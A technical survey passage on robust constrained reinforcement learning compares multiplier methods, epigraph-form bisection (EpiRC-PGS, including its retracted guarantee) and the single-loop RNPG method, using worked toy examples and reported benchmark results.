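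With one known model, a stationary policy could produce the same averages as the coin. Here it would have to try with probability 0.373 to match the coin's reward under the reward's model, but with probability 0.421 to match the coin's rest under the other model. The coin does better because the agent effectively remembers the outcome of the flip, which a stationary policy can't do.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that this kind of randomisation closes the gap in general. In their setup, a policy is drawn at the start of each episode from any finite list of deterministic policies, with any probabilities. They define a mixture's robust value as the average of its policies' worst-case values, weighted by those probabilities. Reward and cost are then linear in the probabilities, so the plotted set is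 convex again, and strong duality follows from Slater's condition.

The definition is conservative because it lets the adversary pick a model after seeing which policy the agent has drawn. If the real environment has one fixed model, the average reward will be no lower than the definition gives, and the average cost no higher. Ma and colleagues respond that the result does not apply to their setting because it changes the set of allowed policies. The two results are compatible because strong duality can fail for stationary policies and still hold for mixtures of policies.

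Knowing that the right multiplier exists doesn't provide a way to find the mixture. To find it, Zhang and colleagues set up a repeated game. In each round, one player finds a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, and the other adjusts the multiplier with a standard online learning rule. The game stops when the averages of the two players' choices are nearly optimal against each other. The first player's task is the hard part. To improve a policy greedily, the learner needs an update that scores each action in a state without depending on the rest of the policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that no such update is a contraction towards the true Lagrangian for every policy and multiplier.

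Zhang and colleagues solve the first player's problem efficiently for contamination sets, under the extra assumption that the task has a fail state, which the agent can never leave and which has the lowest possible value for the reward and for every constraint. The adversary then always jumps to the fail state. If the jump probability is $\varepsilon$, the robust values become ordinary values with a shorter horizon, because the discount factor drops from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$. A single model is then worst for the reward and every constraint, so the problem is an ordinary constrained one and has no duality gap, even for stationary policies. The agent therefore doesn't need to draw a policy at the start.

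Zhang and colleagues tested this version on a simulated car-racing task with limits on driving too slowly and too close to the edge of the track. The original discount factor was 0.95, and the robust learners used 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to jump probabilities of about 2.6 and 5.3 percent. After 25 rounds the duality gap was below 0.01. The researchers then changed the car's power, inertia, brakes and steering. The mixtures trained with lower discount factors satisfied the constraints under more of these changes, and for some changes in steering they also earned more reward. The paper reports these results only as plots, averaged over three random seeds.

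Drawing a policy at the start can be impractical because it requires storing many neural networks. In the racing test, the final policy was an equal mixture of the 25 policies from all the rounds. A designer could shorten the list by calculating each policy's worst-case reward and costs, then solving a small linear program for the probability of drawing each one. With two constraints, an optimal mixture never needs more than three of the policies.

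More seriously, the guarantee holds only on average over the draws. In 55 percent of runs the machine never rests, and the owner knows this as soon as the coin lands. The average may be good enough for a fleet of machines or a task that restarts many times a day. It offers little protection to someone who starts a single machine once. A stationary policy also meets the constraint only in expectation, but it randomizes throughout the run, so no initial draw commits the machine to a violation.

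The owner also can't replace the coin with a policy that averages the action probabilities. In the two-state task, trying to rest with probability 0.45 at every step guarantees a rest of 0.107 but earns only 1.711, less than the best stationary policy. Kitamura and colleagues argue that this error invalidates the result of Zhang and colleagues, because a policy's total reward is neither convex nor concave in its action probabilities. The objection applies to deploying the averaged probabilities but doesn't affect the duality theorem, in which the agent draws a whole policy and the mixture's value is defined as the average of the policies' values.

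Kitamura and colleagues also tested averaged action probabilities in random tasks with five constraints. When the uncertainty set contained five models, averaging the policies of a multiplier-based learner did not produce a feasible policy. With a single model, averaging the visit weights produced a nearly optimal policy, but averaging the action probabilities did not.

### When the gradients for reward and cost cancel

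Even with the right multiplier, a learner has to maximise the Lagrangian. Kitamura and colleagues prove that a policy gradient can get stuck at a poor policy where the reward and cost gradients cancel. They minimise an objective cost, so the following description uses 1 minus that cost as the reward at each step.

The task has four states, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. The agent can "hold" or "go", but its choice matters only in the first two states. The uncertainty set contains just two complete transition models. One model is worst for reward and the other is worst for cost, whether the policy always holds or always goes.

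An agent that always holds earns nothing in the first two states. Going in state 1 earns a reward of 1, adds 1 to the total cost, and takes the agent to state 2. At a multiplier of 1, the reward and the cost cancel in the Lagrangian. Going in state 2 earns no reward, and under the reward's transition model it returns the agent to state 1, which doesn't help an agent that holds there. A small increase in the probability of going in either state therefore does not change the Lagrangian to first order, so gradient updates leave the policy unchanged.

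If both actions change completely, however, the agent moves back and forth between the two states under the reward's model and collects a reward on every second step. Under the cost's model, it goes to state 2 and stays there, so it incurs the extra cost only once. Let $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the largest possible total. Averaged over the four starting states, the worst-case reward rises by $H/4$ and the worst-case cost by only $1/4$. At $\gamma=0.9$ these increases are 2.5 and 0.25, so always going improves the Lagrangian by 2.25.

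To turn the flat spot into a real trap, Kitamura and colleagues make going slightly less attractive by an amount $\delta$. Every small change to the policy then lowers the Lagrangian, but always going is still better than always holding by

$$\frac{\gamma H}{4}-\frac{3\delta H}{4}.$$

Their theorem states a loss of at least $3\gamma H/16$, or about 1.7 at $\gamma=0.9$. The proof sets $\delta=\gamma/4$, which gives only $\gamma H/16$, or about 0.56. Setting $\delta=\gamma/12$ instead gives the stated bound. They also show that, for some budget, an exact search would return the multiplier in this example, so better tuning would not remove the trap. They therefore use a bisection search that follows only one of the two gradients at each step, rather than their sum.

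The example depends on an uncertainty set that is not rectangular, so the adversary cannot choose a model separately for each state. In the first two states, the second model, which keeps the agent in state 2, is worse for reward. The adversary cannot use it when minimising the reward, because the first model lowers the reward by more in the other two states. If the adversary could choose separately for each state, it would keep the agent in state 2 when minimising the reward as well. The agent could then collect the reward of 1 only once, and always holding would be the best policy at this multiplier.

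Rectangular sets can still have traps. In the task with the running and resting machine, whose set is rectangular, always trying to rest is the best policy at a bonus of 2.9, and its Lagrangian is about 0.1 higher than that of never trying. But a learner that starts by trying less than about 7 percent of the time will gradually stop trying. This trap exists only near the critical bonus of $27/11$. At exactly that bonus, always trying and never trying have the same Lagrangian, so a learner loses nothing by reaching either one. Kitamura and colleagues' example is worse because a learner can end up with a loss even at the optimal multiplier.

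In random tasks with a rectangular Kullback–Leibler uncertainty set, the multiplier-based learner failed to find a feasible policy. The experiment doesn't show why. Possible causes include gradients that cancel each other, a duality gap, and a multiplier that keeps changing, so that the learner switches between policies above and below the budget.

### Solving for the policy directly

If the task is small and the uncertainty has a known structure, a designer can avoid multipliers and solve the whole problem with a general-purpose optimiser. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) derives a formulation for this. It models the true transition probabilities as the observed ones plus unknown deviations, $p=\bar p+u$. Linear inequalities and ellipsoids limit the deviations in each state. Deviations for different actions in the same state may depend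 on each other, but those in different states are independent.

The first step is to compute a fixed policy's worst-case cost. Since this cost is not a convex function of the deviations, the trick is to change the unknowns to the visit weight $w(s)$ of each state under the uncertain model and the product $z(s'\mid s,a)=w(s)\,u(s'\mid s,a)$. The balance equations become

$$w(s')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\pi(a\mid s)\big[w(s)\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a)+z(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

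For a fixed policy, these equations are linear in $w$ and $z$. A limit such as $u\le0.1$ becomes $z\le0.1\,w(s)$, which is also linear. The ellipsoids become second-order cone constraints, a type of convex constraint that standard solvers handle well. Dividing $z$ by $w$ recovers the deviations if every state has a positive visit weight, which is guaranteed when the system can start in any state.

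The second step brings in the policy. The largest cost over all deviations must stay within the budget. Strong duality does hold for this inner problem, so the largest cost equals the minimum of another convex problem. Finding one feasible solution of that second problem with a value within the budget is therefore enough to show that the policy meets the constraint. The designer can now search for the policy and this solution together in a single minimisation.

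This problem is not convex either, because it contains products of the policy's action probabilities and the new unknowns. But a solver such as Gurobi can handle these products by repeatedly dividing the search region and discarding parts that cannot contain the best solution. It reports the best feasible policy it has found and a bound on what any policy could achieve. If the policy reaches that bound, it is the best stationary policy. A dent in the set of achievable rewards and costs doesn't affect this method, because it never maximises a Lagrangian over policies. For the machine that runs or rests, it would return $q=8/19$.

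Restricting the search to stationary policies can still exclude better policies, as Varagapriya acknowledges. Earlier work on a special case of these uncertainty sets found a task in which a Markov policy that changes over time beats the best stationary one.

The test problem was to decide when to repair a factory machine, with seven states for its age and repair status. The owner minimises the expected operating cost while keeping the worst-case cost of lost or inferior production below 170. A parameter $\sigma$ controls how far most transition probabilities can deviate from the observed ones. With linear limits only, the solver found the exact optimum for values of $\sigma$ up to 0.07. The guaranteed operating cost rose 48 percent, from 92.7 at $\sigma=0.01$ to 137.5 at $\sigma=0.07$. At $\sigma=0.3$ no stationary policy could meet the limit of 170. The best policies usually randomised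 in one state; at $\sigma=0.07$, the owner repairs a machine in the second age group about half the time.

Adding the ellipsoids made the problem much harder to solve. Even with seven states, many runs reached the four-hour time limit, leaving a gap of up to 18 percent between the best policy found and the bound. Larger problems had a two-hour limit. Unfinished runs had gaps of 3 to 44 percent with ten states and 5 to 88 percent with 25 states, and only one of the 25-state gaps was below 10 percent. Unlike a duality gap, these gaps remain because the solver stopped early, so more time or a better solver can reduce them.

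The method is therefore impractical for a walking robot, but it can serve as a reference for small tasks. A designer could use it to measure how much reward a multiplier-based learner loses, which the learner's training curves do not show. The dual value is another possible reference. In the two-state task it is within 1.6 percent of the best safe reward, but it is a valid bound only if the designer has maximised the Lagrangian exactly. A policy gradient stuck in a trap may give a value that is too low.

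## Bisection on the achievable objective value

A multiplier combines reward and cost into one sum, which causes both the duality gap and the cancelling gradients. Kitamura and colleagues keep the two apart by treating a reward target as one more constraint. Their method checks whether any policy can guarantee a given reward within the budget, then searches for the highest achievable reward. They presented it at ICLR 2025 as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for robust constrained problems. A later erratum withdraws this guarantee. The reformulation is still exact, but the search for a policy at each reward level can get stuck.

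### Reward as a constraint

Let $J_r^-(\pi)$ be a policy's worst-case reward, $J_c^+(\pi)$ its worst-case cost and $z$ a proposed reward level. The largest violation is

$$\Delta_z(\pi)=\max\big\{\,z-J_r^-(\pi),\ \ J_c^+(\pi)-\beta\,\big\}.$$

It is zero or negative exactly when the policy guarantees a reward of at least $z$ and keeps to the budget. The robust constrained problem then becomes

$$\max_z\ z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \min_\pi \Delta_z(\pi)\le 0.$$

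This is the epigraph form, a standard device in optimisation. The epigraph of a function is the region on or above its graph. Kitamura and colleagues minimise an objective cost, so they look for the lowest level that a policy can stay under. With several budgets, the maximum includes the overshoot of each one. According to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), the form avoids a sensitive weight between the objective and the constraint.

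The epigraph form also handles the dents described in the previous section. A straight line of equal Lagrangian value can't reach the bottom of a dent, but policies with the same largest violation lie on an L-shaped line, whose corner fits into the dent.

### Three steps of the search

If a policy guarantees a reward of 1.7 within the budget, it also guarantees 1.6. In general, raising $z$ never decreases $\Delta_z(\pi)$ for any policy, so the smallest violation over all policies never decreases either. This minimum is zero at the best achievable level. These properties make bisection valid. The algorithm tests the midpoint of an interval, then keeps the upper half if that level is achievable and the lower half if it isn't.

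The machine that runs or rests is a good test of bisection, because no multiplier leads to its best stationary policy. If the agent tries to rest with probability $q$, its worst-case reward is $16/(8+3q)$ and its worst-case rest is $2q/(8+q)$. The constraint requires the worst-case rest to be at least 0.1. The reward lies between 0 and 2, so the search starts at the midpoint, 1. For each level, the table gives the policy whose largest violation is smallest.

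| Level tested | Best $q$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case rest | Largest violation | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | −0.122 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.734 | 1.568 | 0.168 | −0.068 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | 0.392 | 1.744 | 0.093 | 0.0065 | 1.5 to 1.75 |

The interval now contains the best achievable level, 1.727. Eight more halvings reduce the interval's width to less than 0.001, and the policies approach $q=8/19$, the best stationary policy.

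At a level of 1.5, the chosen policy both earns more reward and rests more than required. The inner problem maximises the smaller of the two safety margins rather than the reward, so the policy gives up some reward for unneeded rest until the level is close to the best one. EpiRC-PGS therefore ends by computing a policy for the highest level that passed.

### Following the most violated constraint

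For each level, an inner loop searches for the policy with the smallest $\Delta_z$. It computes the worst-case reward and every worst-case cost of the current policy, picks the requirement with the largest violation, and takes a gradient step on that requirement only. If the policy meets every requirement, the loop picks the requirement with the smallest margin.

After the step, the action probabilities may not add up to one, so the algorithm replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities. For example, if a step changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.3, the algorithm subtracts 0.1 from each to get 0.8 and 0.2.

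In the machine task at a level of 1.5, an agent that never tries to rest has 0.5 more reward than it needs and 0.1 too little rest. The loop follows the gradient for rest, which raises $q$. Once $q$ passes 0.734, reward has the smaller margin, so the next step lowers $q$. The updates keep crossing this point without settling, so the loop returns the best policy found rather than the last one. This requires storing only one earlier policy and avoids averaging action probabilities. The next level starts from the previous level's policy.

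The loop can't get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum in this task. The reward violation rises with $q$ and the rest violation falls, so the larger of the two has only one minimum.

### Why the guarantee failed

The published theorem guaranteed a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best reward achievable by a stationary Markov policy and at most $\epsilon$ over budget, after on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ robust evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. It required estimates of the worst-case totals and their gradients accurate to order $\epsilon^2$, and a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. It allowed non-rectangular uncertainty sets, as long as the worst-case totals could be computed.

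The argument builds on a known result for a single total under a single model. If the starting distribution covers every state, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Coverage is needed because the gradient contains no information about states the policy never visits. Suppose the inner loop gets stuck at a policy where one total, under one worst-case model, has the largest violation. That policy is then optimal for that total under that model. Any other policy does at least as badly under the same model, and its worst case is at least as bad as that, so no policy can reduce the largest violation. This reasoning fails for a sum of two gradients because they can cancel.

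The argument works when one violation is clearly the largest, but the search leads to ties because, at the best level, the reward usually equals the level and the cost equals the budget. A policy at a tie can be stuck because a weighted average of the tied gradients vanishes, even if neither gradient does. The proof assumed that one of the tied gradients must then allow no improvement by itself. In their erratum, Kitamura and colleagues give a counterexample with slopes of $-1$ and $1$, which average to zero although neither slope is zero.

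Ties are harmless if reward and cost share one transition model. The weighted average of their gradients is then the gradient of a single combined total in an ordinary decision process. A stuck policy is optimal for that total, so no other policy can reduce both violations. If the worst-case models for reward and cost differ, the average is the gradient of a total that combines returns from two models, and a stuck policy may be far from optimal. The gradient cancellation that the epigraph form was supposed to prevent therefore returns at ties.

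Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, constructed a task in which this happens even without a budget. It has three states, two actions, two possible transition models and a discount factor of 0.9. Leaving one of the states incurs a cost of 1, and one run in ten starts there, so an expected cost of 0.1 is unavoidable. Always choosing the first action achieves this minimum, while always choosing the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Both models give the second policy the same cost, and every small change to it raises the cost under at least one of them. A gradient learner that starts from this policy with a small step size $\eta$ never changes any action probability by more than $3\eta$. Li had also inferred in 2025, from a separate theorem, that the property behind the guarantee fails for robust problems in general.

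The uncertainty set in this example is not rectangular, but requiring rectangular sets would not make the theorem true. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) also prove that the inner problem is NP-hard to approximate for rectangular sets. At a discount factor of 0.9, totals can be as large as 10, and the hardness result applies to any accuracy finer than about 0.37. As in the earlier result for many models, the proof encodes a logical formula. In the tasks it constructs, a computer can calculate the worst-case totals and their gradients exactly in polynomial time, so if a polynomial number of updates were always enough, $\mathsf{P}$ would equal $\mathsf{NP}$.

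They prove that even deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard. With a single budget this decision is easy, since robust value iteration finds the lowest possible worst-case cost. The theorem allows any number of constraints, so it does not by itself show that maximising reward under one budget is hard for rectangular sets.

The order $\epsilon^{-4}$ guarantee holds if every policy has a single worst-case transition model. This includes ordinary constrained problems with one known model and any number of budgets. The guarantee also holds for rectangular robust problems with a single total and no budget. Neither case covers a robust constrained problem in which reward and cost have different worst-case models. It is an open question whether the guarantee holds for robust problems without a budget where errors for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

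EpiRC-PGS remains useful because, when the evaluations are exact, it errs only by rejecting achievable levels. If the inner loop finds a policy with no violation, that policy proves the level achievable. If it finds none, the level may be unachievable or the loop may be stuck, so the bisection can wrongly discard high levels. The best policy that passed is safe, though its return may be lower than what is achievable. If no level passes, the algorithm still returns a policy, which may exceed the budget.

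### Experiments on small random tasks

The erratum doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which tested EpiRC-PGS on randomly generated tasks with five constraints each. In the first setting, the uncertainty set contained five random transition models, with seven states and four actions. In the second, it was a Kullback–Leibler set around one random model, with five states and three actions. The third setting had one known model. Kitamura and colleagues chose budgets that at least one policy could meet, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

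The main baseline adjusted a multiplier for each constraint in an outer loop and followed the gradient of the Lagrangian in an inner loop. The comparison is reasonably fair because both methods used the same number of inner updates and the same policy step size. A second baseline averaged the action probabilities of the policies that the first produced.

| Setting | EpiRC-PGS | Multipliers | Multipliers with averaged action probabilities |
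|---|---|---|---|
| Five random models | feasible | not singled out as a failure | no feasible policy |
| Kullback–Leibler set | feasible | no feasible policy | not singled out as a failure |
| One known model | feasible and near-optimal | not singled out as a failure | not near-optimal |

Kitamura and colleagues used a linear program to compute the optimal value in the setting with one known model, but they had no such reference for the two robust settings. In those settings, EpiRC-PGS quickly found feasible policies with a low objective cost, but the results don't show how close these policies were to optimal. Small random tasks may also contain few of the traps built into a designed counterexample.

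The experiments used far fewer updates than the theorem requires. In the task with five models, where the discount factor was 0.995, the inner loop ran for 10,000 updates. The theorem's count grows with the fourteenth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here contributes a factor of about $10^{32}$. Even if the proof had been correct, it would not have explained why the method worked so quickly.

### Noisy evaluations

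Bisection never returns to a discarded half of the interval, so one wrong answer can affect the rest of the search. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, argue that such searches fail when estimates of the robust values are noisy, and that the perfect estimates they need may be impossible to obtain in large state spaces.

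In the machine task, the smallest possible violation at a level of 1.75 is 0.0065, so an estimate that is too optimistic by only 0.007 makes this level seem achievable. The search then discards every lower level, including the true best one. The consequences are mild, though, because the policy for 1.75 still guarantees a rest of 0.093, close to the required 0.1. The designer could prevent the violation by asking for slightly more rest than necessary.

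Kitamura and colleagues address imperfect estimates in a separate theorem. It states that if every evaluation is accurate to within $e$ and the inner loop solves its problem exactly, the final policy is within $2e$ of optimal, apart from the width of the last interval. This bound is too small when the budget is tight. Suppose that in the machine task every evaluation understates both reward and rest by 0.01. The search then returns a policy with a true rest of 0.11 and a reward of 1.703, which is 0.025 below the best and so outside the bound of 0.02. Understating the rest has the same effect as raising the requirement, and near the best policy each extra unit of guaranteed rest lowers the reward by about 2.5 units. The loss would be greater in a task where extra rest lowers the reward more. The proof leaves out this effect because it assumes that only the reward term matters at the optimal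 policy.

Random errors require more careful testing because a single large one can send the search into the wrong half of the interval. If each of eleven answers has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent. Repeating each evaluation and averaging the results lowers this risk, so bisection can still work with noise but needs more evaluations.

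Satheesh and colleagues put the total at about $\epsilon^{-6}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and attribute this to the bisection. But the bisection adds only a logarithmic factor, because each halving doubles the precision. Most of the samples go to the inner loop, which requires $\epsilon^{-4}$ evaluations. Their total is consistent with evaluations accurate to order $\epsilon$, which typically take $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples each. The withdrawn theorem required accuracy of order $\epsilon^2$, which would bring the total to about $\epsilon^{-8}$.

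### The cost of two nested loops

Every level requires a new policy optimisation, and each policy update requires a robust evaluation of the reward and all the costs. Starting from the previous level's policy saves some of this work, but Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge that nested loops are often inefficient when the inner problem takes a lot of computation to solve.

They considered merging the loops by attaching a multiplier to the condition $\min_\pi\Delta_z(\pi)\le0$ and updating the policy, the level and the multiplier together. This would again require strong duality, which they could not prove because the smallest violation may not be convex in the level. In the machine task it isn't convex. The smallest violation is $-0.068$ at a level of 1.5 and 0.075 at 2, so a convex function could be at most about 0.003 at 1.75, but it is 0.0065. The best multiplier would give an upper bound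 of about 1.747 on the achievable reward of 1.727, so merging the loops brings back a duality gap.

Another option is to train for many levels at once. In an earlier application to constrained control, *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) trains a neural network that takes both the state and the level as inputs. Bisection can then query the network without training a new policy for each level. The paper also trains a second network to predict the best level for each state, so the deployed controller doesn't have to search.

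*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) reports that training at randomly chosen levels adds noise and destabilises learning, and that searching for the level at every step of deployment can be too slow for real-time control. Its method instead computes the best level during training, using the current value estimates. Ganguly and colleagues drop the search over levels and report that this reduces computation time.

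## Single-loop methods that switch between reward and constraint

Bisection optimises a policy for one reward level after another. Two methods published in 2025 need only one training run, in which each update improves either the worst-case reward or the worst-case cost. Robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), which Ganguly and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, compares the two on a fixed scale and improves whichever is worse. Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), by Ma and colleagues, reduces the cost when it exceeds the budget and otherwise raises the reward. Both methods have convergence theorems, but neither theorem guarantees the best safe policy in an ordinary task where the budget limits the reward.

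### A fixed scale inside a maximum

Suppose that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so no discounted total exceeds $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy's shortfall is the amount by which its worst-case reward falls below $H$. RNPG minimises

$$\Phi(\pi)=\max\Big\{\frac{H-J_r^-(\pi)}{M},\ \ J_c^+(\pi)-\beta\Big\},$$

where $M$ is a large fixed number. With several budgets, the maximum includes the overshoot of each one. Ganguly and colleagues, who minimise an objective cost in place of the shortfall, write the scale $M$ as $\lambda$, although it isn't a multiplier.

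The formula resembles the largest violation in the epigraph form, where the designer searches for the reward level at which the smallest possible violation is zero. RNPG avoids this search by fixing the level at $H$, which is usually unattainable, and dividing the reward shortfall by $M$ so that even a small constraint violation outweighs it.

When a multiplier adds the cost to the objective, every reduction in cost improves the total, even if the policy is already safe, whereas in a maximum, extra safety makes no difference once the shortfall term is larger. This matters for the machine that runs or rests, where no multiplier leads to the best stationary policy. With $M=50$, $\Phi$ is smallest when the agent tries to rest with probability 0.398, close to the best safe value of 0.421. This policy guarantees a reward of 1.740 and a rest of 0.095, while the best safe policy guarantees a reward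 of 1.727 and the required rest of 0.1.

The small violation results from the method itself. In this task, the two terms are equal at the minimum, so the violation is positive because the shortfall is positive. A larger $M$ makes the violation smaller.

### How the scale limits the violation

The best feasible policy $\pi^*$ doesn't exceed the budget, and its shortfall is at most $H$. Therefore $\Phi(\pi^*)\le H/M$. A policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises $\Phi$ can't have a higher value than $\pi^*$, so

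$$J_c^+(\hat\pi)-\beta\ \le\ \Phi(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \Phi(\pi^*)\ \le\ \frac{H}{M}.$$

With $M=2H/\epsilon$, the violation is at most $\epsilon/2$, and the other half of $\epsilon$ allows for a learner that stops before reaching the exact minimum. The same comparison shows that $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much worst-case reward as $\pi^*$, because its scaled shortfall can't be larger.

To remove the violation, the designer can lower the budget by a margin $\xi$ and set $M=2H/\xi$. If some policy meets the lower budget, the minimiser exceeds it by at most $\xi/2$ and so stays within the original budget. In the machine task, requiring a rest of 0.11 instead of 0.1 and setting $M=400$ gives a guaranteed rest of 0.109 and a reward of about 1.70.

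### The update and its guarantees

At each iteration, RNPG computes the current policy's worst-case reward and cost and finds the larger term of $\Phi$. It then takes a mirror-descent step in every state on that term alone. If the cost term is larger, the update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\alpha Q_c(s,a)},$$

and if the shortfall is larger,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha Q_r(s,a)/M}.$$

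Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and each $Q$ uses the transition model that is worst for its own total. With $\alpha=1$ and two equally likely actions, a cost difference of 1 lowers the costlier action's probability to 0.27, but a reward difference of 1 raises the better action's probability only to 0.505 when $M=50$. The policy's cost therefore rises slowly toward the budget and falls quickly after exceeding it. The learner returns the policy with the lowest $\Phi$ found during training.

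The theorem bounds the error in $\Phi$ remaining after $T$ updates by a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$. Since $\Phi$ divides the reward shortfall by $M$, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best reward requires an error of at most $\epsilon/M$. If the designer knows a margin $\xi$ by which the optimal policy stays under the budget, $M$ doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, and the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations to find a policy with no violation. Without a known margin, $M$ must grow as $1/\epsilon$, so the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations, and the policy may exceed the budget by up to $\epsilon$.

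The known margin requires the optimal policy itself to stay well under the budget. This is much stronger than Slater's condition, which requires only that some policy does so. Suppose the stronger condition holds, the uncertainty set is rectangular, and the task can start in any state. Then every sufficiently small change to the optimal policy stays within the budget, so no such change can raise the worst-case reward. But without a budget, a small shift towards the actions with the highest robust value improves any policy that isn't already optimal. The optimal policy under the budget must therefore also be optimal without it. The faster guarantee thus covers only tasks in which the budget doesn't lower the best achievable worst-case reward, which excludes both the machine and the A/B example.

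The iteration counts also hide large constants. The faster theorem includes a factor of $H^2$, but its derivation gives $H^4$ because $M$ contains $H$. An assumption described below contributes another factor of at least $H^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the product of these factors is at least $10^{12}$, whereas the experiments used 1,000 updates.

Because robust evaluations are noisy, each one requires many samples, which Ganguly and colleagues put on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$. That is enough when $M$ is fixed, but without a known margin the cost estimates must be accurate to order $\epsilon^2$. Each evaluation then takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples and the whole run about $\epsilon^{-8}$, the same order as the robust primal-dual method.

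### One best policy from every starting state

Both guarantees assume that a single policy minimises $\Phi$ from every starting state. Ganguly and colleagues point to similar assumptions in work on rectangular robust problems without a budget, where a policy that is best from every state always exists. With a budget, the best policy usually depends on where the task starts. For example, a machine that starts at rest gets more rest than it needs from its first step and should never try to rest again, while one that starts running should try to rest with probability 0.42.

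In the machine task this does no harm, since the agent has a choice in only one state and RNPG still finds the right probability. In the A/B example, however, the right probability of pushing in A depends on where the agent starts. If it starts in A, its cost is 10 even if it never pushes, which exceeds the budget of 7.5, so it should never push there. If it starts at the fork, it should push in A with probability 2/7.

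RNPG fails on this example. Pushing adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the cost in both A and B, so every update changes the odds of pushing by the same factor in both states. Because RNPG starts with equal probabilities for all actions, the probabilities of pushing in A and B are always equal. To meet the budget, the agent can push only half the time in each state, which guarantees a reward of 4.0. The best safe policy guarantees 4.57, and even pushing only in B guarantees 4.4.

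The cause is the same as for the greedy step. A plain policy gradient includes the visit weights, but the natural gradient cancels them, so RNPG does not account for A having more weight in the cost than in the reward.

Kitamura and colleagues had warned in their paper on bisection that natural policy gradients designed for rectangular sets don't apply to such a maximum. Taking the largest of several violations in effect lets the adversary choose which total to attack. It chooses once for the whole task rather than separately in each state, so the combined problem is no longer rectangular.

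The convergence proof uses an even stronger form of the assumption. When the cost term is the larger one, it requires the best policy's worst-case cost to be no higher than the current policy's from every state, not just a lower $\Phi$. Suppose the current policy pushes only in A, which exceeds the budget. The best policy pushes in B, so its worst-case cost from B is 1 higher than the current policy's, and the inequality fails.

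Another assumption limits the uncertainty set. For some $\rho<1$, every model in the set must satisfy

$$\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)\le\rho\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a).$$

This condition is much stronger than requiring the nominal model to allow every transition that the other models allow, which is how Ganguly and colleagues justify it. At $\gamma=0.99$, no model may raise the probability of any next state by more than about one percent of its nominal value. The nominal model belongs to the set, so $\rho$ is also at least $\gamma$, which produces the extra factor of $H^2$. The algorithm doesn't use $\rho$, and the experiments didn't enforce the condition.

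Some such restriction is unavoidable because the hardness result in the erratum by Kitamura and colleagues also holds for rectangular sets. RNPG's assumptions must therefore exclude the hard cases, and the A/B example shows that they also exclude some easy ones.

### Results on four small tasks

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with EpiRC-PGS on four tasks with one constraint each. In River-swim, a swimmer moves left or right between six islands. The rightmost island gives a reward of 1 per step but has a cost of 0.9 because of strong currents, while the middle islands give almost no reward and have almost no cost. Garnet is a randomly generated task with 15 states and 20 actions, in which a second kind of reward must reach a minimum. The other two tasks use four-by-four grids with randomly placed hazards.

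RNPG used $M=50$ in every task and a discount factor of 0.99. The times for EpiRC-PGS cover discount factors from 0.9 to 0.995, and its reward and constraint values are for 0.99.

| Task and limit | RNPG time | EpiRC-PGS time | RNPG reward; constraint | EpiRC-PGS reward; constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim, at most 42.5 | 49 s | 191–290 s | 102.1; 42.2 | 121.2; 48.1 |
| Garnet, at least 90 | 78 s | 290–453 s | 208.1; 98.7 | 100.6; 108.3 |
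| Frozen lake, at most 52.5 | 160 s | 454–620 s | 109.2; 39.2 | 60.3; 57.7 |
| Garbage collection, at most 52.5 | 177 s | 345–490 s | 172.2; 22.1 | 142.5; 55.6 |

RNPG was the only method to meet the River-swim limit of 42.5, with a cost of 42.2. EpiRC-PGS exceeded the limit at all three discount factors. RPPG, a variant of RNPG that takes ordinary gradient steps and projects the result back onto valid probabilities, also exceeded it, with a cost of 43.1. However, the paper's list of settings gives the limit as 42, which RNPG slightly exceeds too.

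The absolute numbers also need caution. In three of the four tasks, no step gives a reward above 1, so a discounted total at $\gamma=0.99$ can't exceed 100. The reported rewards reach 172, so they must be on another scale. They are more useful for ranking the methods than for judging how close a policy is to optimal.

Ganguly and colleagues attribute RNPG's speed to its lack of bisection. But they gave EpiRC-PGS ten reward levels with 100 updates each, to match the 1,000 updates of the other methods. Bisection therefore adds only about ten evaluations, which can't explain a fourfold difference in running time. Much of the difference must come from the implementation or the amount of computation in each update.

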